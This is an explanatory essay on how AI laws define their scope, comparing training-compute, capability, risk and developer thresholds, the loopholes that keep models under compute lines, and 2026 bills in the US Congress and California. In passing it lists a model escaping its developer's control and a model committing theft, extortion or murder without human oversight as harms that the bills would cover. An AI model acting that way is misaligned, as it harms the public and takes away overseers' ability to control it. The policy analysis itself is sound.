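# Regulating AI by Its Causal Pathway to Real-World Effect or by Compute and Capability Thresholds

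## What it means to set the scope of an AI rule

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through many separate laws, which often have little in common. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Some deal with faked pictures of politicians, some with hiring software that discriminates, and some with the possibility that an advanced system escapes its makers' control. News reports described both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 as landmark AI laws, but Colorado's covers bias in automated decisions while California's covers catastrophes that the most advanced models might cause, so a company can easily be subject to one and not the other.

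Every such law needs a scope rule, which determines the systems, companies or activities the law covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists four things for a scope rule to settle: what the law covers, whom it binds, where it applies and from what date. Schuett thinks lawmakers cannot settle the first by writing that the law applies to "AI" and defining the term, because most definitions include programs that nobody needs to regulate, such as software that plays games. Some definitions also exclude dangerous systems. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians does not count. Lawmakers therefore look for a narrower feature to define what the law covers, and most of the dispute over AI scope is about which feature to choose.

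### Scope, duty and timing

The scope of a law is separate from what the law requires of those it covers and when in a system's life the requirement applies, though people often confuse the three. For example, a law might cover every company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing. That scope alone doesn't require the companies to do anything. The legislature could then require them to publish a safety plan, apply for a licence, or pay for any damage their models cause. It could require the plan before training starts, or only before the public can use the model.

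In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the question of whom a law covers from the question of what it requires. They argue that a law on the most advanced AI should cover developers based on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and they leave open whether its duties should be light or heavy. The distinction is useful in debate because a complaint that a law is too burdensome may be about its duties, in which case changing its scope will not answer the complaint. Still, scope and duties affect each other. If the only duty is to file a short notice, covering a few hundred harmless models does little damage. If developers must obtain a licence, covering the same models could shut down harmless research.

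A legislature can aim a rule at one stage of an AI system's life and have officials check compliance at another. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), a draft paper about software that scores borrowers or screens job applicants, distinguishes three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A legislature might forbid lenders to use a trained credit model that turns down qualified applicants from one group more often than another, but have inspectors check only after a year of use. The published version (2025) argues that the middle stage offers a special opportunity because earlier rules are rigid and later ones blunt. A regulator can run thousands of invented applications through a trained model before lenders use it on real borrowers, which is hard to do with a loan officer.

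Whether to act before harm or after it is an old question in law. Rules that apply beforehand suit harms that nobody can undo, and harms that happen too fast for anyone to respond, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. But they require legislators to predict harms, and because AI has so many uses, those predictions tend to be too broad. Waiting lets society learn from what goes wrong, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, but people are injured in the meantime, and many of them cannot afford a lawsuit. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, is also wary of preventive laws, because they are usually written on the assumption that people will adopt the technology and that its flaws can be fixed, and they seldom compensate anyone it injures.

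### From chips to effects

A legislature that wants to reduce losses caused by AI can write its rule around any of the steps that lead to them. Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company and spends some weeks training a model on them. The developer tests the model and finds that it writes good code and decent business letters. A wholesaler then licenses the model, connects it to the company's email and bank account, and lets it pay invoices up to €5,000. One morning the system pays a forged invoice, and the wholesaler loses the money.

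| Link | Who controls it | What a scope rule could use | When someone first knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, cloud companies | Chip speed, identity of the buyer | Before the sale |
| Training run | Developer | Arithmetic operations, money spent | Roughly, before training starts |
| Model | Developer | Number of parameters, kind of training data | By the end of training |
| Measured ability | Developer, outside testers | Test results | After training |
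| System with tools and permissions | Deployer | Which accounts it can use, who must approve | When the deployer sets it up |
| Action | Deployer, banks, marketplaces | Payments, messages, commands to a machine | As it happens |
| Effect | Nobody, fully | Losses, injuries, number of people affected | Afterwards |

What a law can require depends on when a developer can tell that the law applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, notes that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, while test results come later and effects on the public later still. If a company learns only after release that a law covers it, the law's rules on handling training data come too late to affect how it trained that model.

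A rule's position on the chain also determines how much the rule-maker can know about the harm. Near the top, enforcement is fairly easy because so few firms operate there. ASML alone supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use. But the same chip can serve climate research or weapons development, and a rule about chips affects both. The wholesaler, near the bottom, knows exactly which invoices its system pays, but somebody would have to watch a great many wholesalers. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest choosing by how much context it takes to recognise the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful in any setting, so a rule far up the chain makes sense. The skill needed to write a phishing email is also used to write honest advertising, and only someone close to the use can tell the difference.

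### Model and system, developer and deployer

When the wholesaler's model gained access to the bank account, the system changed but the model did not. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that someone builds around it, including its tools, permissions and interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened nearly 900 academic papers and reviewed over 80 policy and standards documents, and found the boundary between the two unclear in much of what they read.

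Under one proposed test, a model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. Standing instructions written by a deployer and databases that the system searches fall outside the model. A small set of extra parameters that someone trains later and attaches falls inside. Filters that screen inputs and outputs can fall on either side, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. An agent, meaning software that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools, is always a system under this test. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Under its recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

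Courts and regulators have already dealt with cases where the difference between a model and the service built on it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat of producing obscene material because the parts they had built around the model had led it to generate that material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over its use of personal data, and service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but Sun and colleagues observe that any personal data the underlying model had absorbed in training may have remained in it. A rule whose scope depends only on the model will therefore treat the wholesaler's payment agent and a spelling checker alike if the same model runs both.

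A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts a system that uses the model to work. One firm may do both. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them, and Google fills both roles and also rents out cloud computing. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate the role, whichever company fills it. Which role should carry a given duty is often debatable. Lawyers like to start with the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice.

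### Proxies and their errors

Legislators care about the harm at the end of the causal chain, such as deaths or lost money, but a preventive rule has to apply before any of it happens. They therefore write the rule around a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the harm. Other fields of law routinely do the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives several examples, including the US Federal Reserve's closer scrutiny of banks with $250 billion or more in assets and the EU's heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Because risk rises gradually and a threshold is sharp, some cases will always fall on the wrong side.

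A rule can cover both too much and too little, as a speed limit shows. Suppose a town sets a limit of 50 kilometres an hour to prevent crashes. The limit is over-inclusive because it forbids a careful driver from doing 60 on a straight, empty road on a dry morning, which the town had no reason to forbid. It is also under-inclusive because it allows somebody to drive past a school at 45 in thick fog on worn tyres. The town could instead forbid dangerous driving, which would cover exactly the driving it wants to prevent. But then drivers and police would have to argue about what "dangerous" means, often after a crash, whereas a driver can check a speed limit against the speedometer.

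The speed limit can also become outdated. If the town chose 50 when cars had poor brakes, the limit will prohibit more and more safe driving as brakes improve. It will also allow more driving that is dangerous if people take up a new vehicle that is deadly at 30.

AI changes quickly, and the proxies used to regulate it are often several steps removed from the harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns about relying on one proxy for another. Training compute stands in for a model's capabilities, which in turn stand in for its risk, so the rule can become less accurate if either relationship changes. Companies can also avoid the rule's duties by arranging their work to stay just under the threshold. To revise a regulation, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments, which can take anywhere from several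 months to several years. A scope rule should therefore be judged both on the day it takes effect and by how well its proxy continues to identify the cases legislators meant to cover as the technology changes.

### The candidates

A compute threshold covers models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold covers models that testing shows can do a stated task, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, a definition that the risk categories of the EU AI Act do not meet. A developer threshold covers companies based on a feature of the company, such as annual research spending. A use rule covers every system that does a certain job, such as ranking job applicants, whatever model it uses. A causal-pathway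 rule covers systems based on how their outputs affect the world, whether through a machine they control, software that carries out their requests, or a person who acts on what they produce.

Lawmakers often combine these criteria. Schuett favours this and gives the example of a rule for facial recognition (a use) by police (a user) with supervised learning (a training method). Adding a criterion with "or" widens the law and guards against under-inclusion, while adding one with "and" narrows it and guards against over-inclusion. California's legislature tried both within a few months on SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered models above a compute threshold, or models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above it. The final version dropped that alternative and covered a newly trained model only if it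 passed the compute threshold and its compute had cost more than $100 million.

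## Thresholds on training compute

The number of operations it takes to train a language model depends mostly on the size of the network and the amount of text it learns from. Developers break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token. When it predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works back through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about four more. So the usual estimate is:

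training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula includes only the parameters in use.

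The count can also start from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would keep more than half a million such chips busy for a week, and in practice more, because real chips never run at full speed for that long. The hardware count relies on records from whoever owns the chips, while the first method relies on the developer's own figures, so a regulator can check one against the other.

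### Which operations count

The formula covers pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Sometimes another model generates part of the training text, called synthetic data. All of this takes compute, and a law has to specify how much of it to include.

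Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. The research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, so there was no evidence for setting a limit on pre-training and fine-tuning combined. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in every case they knew of except a small robotics model. And since many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, each would have had to repeat the count.

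The 1% figure soon went out of date. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written in 2025 by Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind, estimated that compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning also improved performance much more for the same compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than 10% as much compute as the original. The score on a test of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

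Reinforcement learning can also be very inefficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of a task that would take a person an hour and a half. A model might write a million tokens attempting it, and if the only feedback is pass or fail, the developer gets less than one bit of information. The same number of operations may therefore add a lot of ability or hardly any, depending on the stage of training, but a simple total counts them equally.

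*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines which operations the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, would include in training compute. Its findings and Epoch AI's are roughly as follows.

| Compute spent on | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning before release | Included | Unclear |
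| Writing synthetic data | Included | Left out |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Not addressed in the text | Not addressed |
| Answering users after release | Apparently left out | Not addressed |

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning only where the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, a developer could have pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with the same number, and stayed outside the law.

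### Why regulators still use it

Training compute has practical advantages that are hard to find in any other measure. Developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, so those whose models will cross the threshold can tighten security before there is a model to steal. A cloud company can confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable, but Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using the same methods can get under a compute threshold only by training a worse model.

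Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because training runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, and for 10²⁵ at about $7 million, using a rental-price assumption they call optimistic. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10²⁵ and no known model above 10²⁶. Caputo (2025) adds that while pre-training runs kept growing, regulators could easily see the huge amounts of chips and energy they required, and could roughly forecast a model's capabilities from the size of its run.

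Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but loss is only a rough guide to ability. Small improvements in loss can produce a sudden jump in performance on a particular task, and the risk from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

They conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government, test the model and assess the risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. Precautions such as strong security can apply from the start, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless. They reason that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties, and that heavier ones should wait for better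 evidence. They would not base most AI rules on compute, since a hiring tool can discriminate and a model can infringe copyright at any size.

A compute threshold set above every existing model covers only the next generation and may miss models that are already dangerous. A threshold set well below the best models leaves a margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless. In 2024 the American order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations was above every known model, while the EU's 10²⁵ already covered several. The order also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this one, because specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models need and depend much more on the quality of their data. A threshold low enough to cover the risky tools would also cover a large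 number of laboratories.

### How a fixed line decays

Training methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. Suppose the number they need falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ after t years. It will take 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so:

t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If a legislature chose 10²⁶ because of what models trained with that much compute could do, then after 2.1 years the threshold would miss models with the same abilities trained on a tenth of the compute. It would start missing such models earlier, after the first small improvement in methods, because a developer could then reach the same abilities with compute just under the threshold.

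The result depends heavily on the rate. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same gap would open in one year, and at sixtyfold in under seven months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the sixtyfold estimate, which covers how fast later developers can match an ability that the leaders have already reached. That is the right quantity for a compute threshold, but the estimate is shaky. A commenter objected that the results vary very widely and change with choices that shouldn't matter much. For the most capable group of models, one check gave a fall of about three thousandfold a year, which is hard to believe.

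Evidence from 2026 suggests that the compute needed for a given capability is falling faster than in earlier years, but it does not establish a rate. In November OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss can fall because developers use more compute or because they use it more efficiently, so this finding does not show how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute.

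On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reports that some used far fewer. McCandlish said much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on them. He also said a rule relying only on a 10²⁶ threshold would miss some strong models.

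The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, so the low figure does not come from leaving out the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov puts Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ and guesses that the new methods of 2026 make the same compute about three times as effective. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build a model as good as Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations, right at the threshold.

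Nesov had earlier guessed that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the estimate after the disclosure. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret from competitors, and McCandlish said that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. A regulator who can demand records can easily verify compute, but legislatures have often had to set thresholds using outsiders' estimates.

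A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $7 million in 2024, would cost under $1 million by around 2030, and many more organisations could afford to cross the threshold. Regulators might also learn that models trained with that much compute pose little danger, which would be a reason to raise the threshold, while more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler therefore say it is not obvious whether a threshold should move up or down.

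### Ways to stay under the line

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several techniques that let a developer keep a model's ability while reducing its official compute, and suggest wording to close each loophole.

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop pre-training below it and continue under the name of fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would prevent this, but it would also cover the tens of thousands of modified models that people share online. One proposal is to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The proposed cutoff is based on a well-known scaling study, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall in loss is taken as the smallest improvement that is clearly more than noise, and on that curve it requires 14.4% more compute. For example, if a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer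 added another 2 × 10²⁵, the addition would count because it is 22% of the original, and the total would exceed 10²⁶. Small adjustments for tone or safety would not count.

This rule works for disguised pre-training, where the extra compute does the same job as the original. Reinforcement learning is harder to catch this way. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's training compute, so a 15% rule would not have covered it, even though the extra training changed what the model could do far more than a 2% fall in loss would suggest.

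A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and then continue training the larger network. Experiments with this technique saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for models built this way.

Distillation saves more compute. A large "teacher" model produces answers, or the probabilities behind its answers, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. The student can learn much faster this way than from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's Orca learned from OpenAI's models using about a tenth of the compute that ChatGPT took. Meta used the technique for the smaller models in its Llama 4 family. A rule that counts only the student's training leaves out the teacher's,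 which accounts for most of the compute behind the student's abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that is below the threshold.

Two fixes have been proposed for distilled models. A law could cover any student model whose teacher's training compute exceeded the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first is more precise, but it assumes that the student's developer knows how much compute the teacher took. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, as it did for Orca, the developer probably doesn't. The second avoids this problem, but the compute saved by distillation varies so much that a single factor of ten will often be wrong. It would also cover more developers, but at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and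 fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴.

The last way to stay under a training-compute threshold is to use more compute when the model runs. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or write a thousand answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each request can make up for training with about 100 times less. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run at 1,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Beyond that, the gains level off for most tasks but go further in mathematics and programming.

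They propose converting the extra compute at use into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. They see two problems with this. Users pay for the extra compute on every request, so relying on it may often be uneconomic. And in mathematics and programming, where the savings are largest, a regulator would have to watch hundreds of models above 10²³. It is also unclear who would do the counting, because the deployer or the user often decides how long a model works on a problem, and the developer of an open-weight model has no way of finding out. Meanwhile, running models at scale is getting much easier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for compute capacity as a whole.

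### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described the bill's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish said in December that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, and that this was reasonable.

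David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post about a draft bill in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued the rule would help established companies, because large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The threshold is about one hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations that the article associates with leading models.

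McCandlish's figures, published four days later, weaken the comparison with 10²⁷. If most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of models that advanced the frontier. But Sacks has a point about the word "eventually". As chips get cheaper, a rule based on 10²⁵ alone would cover a growing number of start-ups, many with models well behind the best.

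The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's proposal are meant to prevent that. If the bill keeps them, a start-up could train a model with 10²⁵ operations and stay outside the law until it earned or spent very large sums. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to companies that are no longer small. If Congress dropped the conditions, he would be largely right. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that other American bills also often combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

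### Repairing the proxy

Most compute thresholds can be revised. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure to reflect better algorithms or hardware, the 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its conditions regularly, and Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a yearly review would leave the threshold at most three times too high, which is tolerable for a filter. If it falls sixtyfold, a yearly review would be far too slow, and the procedures US agencies must follow can take years.

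Epoch AI doubts that periodically lowering the compute threshold would be enough. That would work if pre-training were only becoming more efficient, but the kinds of training that produce capability are also changing, and nobody understands well how much each contributes or how they interact. A regulator could therefore lower the threshold on schedule and still count the wrong operations.

Thresholds could instead be set on loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss already reflects improvements in pre-training methods, so a developer could not stay under the limit by using compute more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities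 for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss figures and warning that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

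Adding a revenue test to a compute test exempts small companies, including any with a dangerous model. A team of six built Orca. If a team that size distilled a model that was very good at breaking into computers, it would meet neither test in Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and can also designate smaller models directly.

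## Thresholds on capability, on expected harm and on the developer

If training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, legislators could instead regulate models that show a dangerous ability in tests, models whose expected harm is too high, or companies that spend enough on AI to be building the most advanced systems.

To compare these thresholds, suppose a company spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, earns $700 million a year from AI, and trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's compute threshold and below California's. The model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

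### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold consists of a set of tests, a score, and a consequence for reaching that score. For example, a regulator might build 40 simulated company networks and require extra safeguards before the release of any model that can break into at least 20 of them without human help.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with capability and compute thresholds. Nobody can yet estimate risk reliably, but capability is easier to evaluate and is a closer proxy for risk than compute is. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter and base decisions about safeguards on test results.

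A test score depends a great deal on how hard the testers try. Suppose the invented model has a 15% chance of breaking into any one of the networks each time it tries. If the testers allow one attempt per network, they should expect about 6 successes out of 40, far below the threshold. If they allow ten attempts, and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success on a given network is:

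1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

They should then expect about 32 successes, far above it. Which figure is more realistic depends on the attacker. A criminal group that doesn't care which company it robs can keep trying, but a group that wants to get into one particular bank may have only one chance before the bank's staff notice.

The score also depends on the tools testers give the model, such as software that scans networks, a place to keep notes, or a program that divides the work among several copies of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that much of an AI system's ability now comes from this surrounding software and from the computing power used to run it. Tests of the bare model may therefore understate the ability of a system that a customer or thief later builds from it. A low score shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, could not get the model to do the task.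 A developer that pays for the tests has a reason to let the testers stop early if a high score would delay its product.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once most new models score near the top, a regulator can no longer use the test to tell which of them is more capable. When researchers released MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, the best model answered about 44% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 answered about 86% correctly in 2023. If every new model could break into all 40 simulated networks, a rule based on that test would cover all of them, including many that gave attackers nothing new. The regulator would need a harder test, and would have to keep it secret so that developers could not train their models on it.

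This makes it hard to write a test into law. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare a law that prescribes the exact testing protocol with one that only requires systems to be safe. A prescribed protocol is clearer and easier to enforce, but it can quickly go out of date and encourage developers to follow it mechanically. A general safety requirement adapts better but leaves developers unsure what to do. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more.

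The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, takes a similar approach. Under the bill, large developers choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could lead to catastrophe. The largest must also hire licensed outside evaluators, who must explain how they will keep their tests current. The government must revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to design a duty, but it would not work as a rule for the law's scope, because a developer could then choose the tests that decide whether the law applies to it.

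A capability threshold also applies late, because developers can't test a model until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to regulation. A legislature can remove this incentive by requiring tests from every developer above a compute threshold. But if that threshold were 10²⁶ operations, nobody would have to test the invented model.

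### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a regulator could require that an AI system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing $1 billion of damage in a year by more than half a percentage point.

Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

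To apply the half-point limit to the invented model, somebody has to estimate how many people would misuse it and how much it would help them. Suppose 20 criminal groups would use it to attempt a major attack in a given year. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. With it, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is:

without the model: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.2%

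with the model: 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1.0%

The model adds 0.8 percentage points, which is over the limit. With ten such groups instead of twenty, it would add about 0.4 points and be under the limit. Nobody knows which number is right, and no test of the model would show it.

A risk estimate includes factors that a capability test misses. If companies fixed the weaknesses that the model exploits, the risk would fall and the developer could relax its safeguards, even though the model was just as capable.

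Koessler and her co-authors recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

Deciding the acceptable risk first makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more once it has a finished model to sell. But a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how to weigh possible deaths against a model's benefits.

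### The harm test in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk met every part of a narrow test, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
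- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft sets only half of a risk threshold, because it gives numbers for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood. "Foreseeable" means that somebody could expect the harm, and "imminent" means that it could happen soon, but neither word indicates how probable it must be. In the example above, the invented model adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. The cause is on the list and the damage is large enough, but the government would struggle to show that the attack was imminent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to make its case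 to a federal judge, who would then have to decide how likely the harm must be.

The list of causes leaves out some very large losses. If the invented model managed investments for thousands of companies and lost $2 billion through a mistake, the loss would be twice the limit but would not have come from any of the three causes.

The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as theft, extortion, assault or murder that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The Act would still probably leave out the bad investments, and it does not treat a fall in share value as property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident. If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or a million.

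TechSpot mocked Anthropic's thresholds because $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would not meet them. CSIS found that other American bills have similar thresholds, typically defining catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Thresholds of this kind can also protect developers. Fortune (2026) describes an Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, that would shield frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a competing bill.

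Safety advocates objected mostly to how hard it would be to block a model under Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

The two bills set nearly the same harm limits but differ in procedure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first, and the developer could then demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could block anything. Both bills would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model on these grounds.

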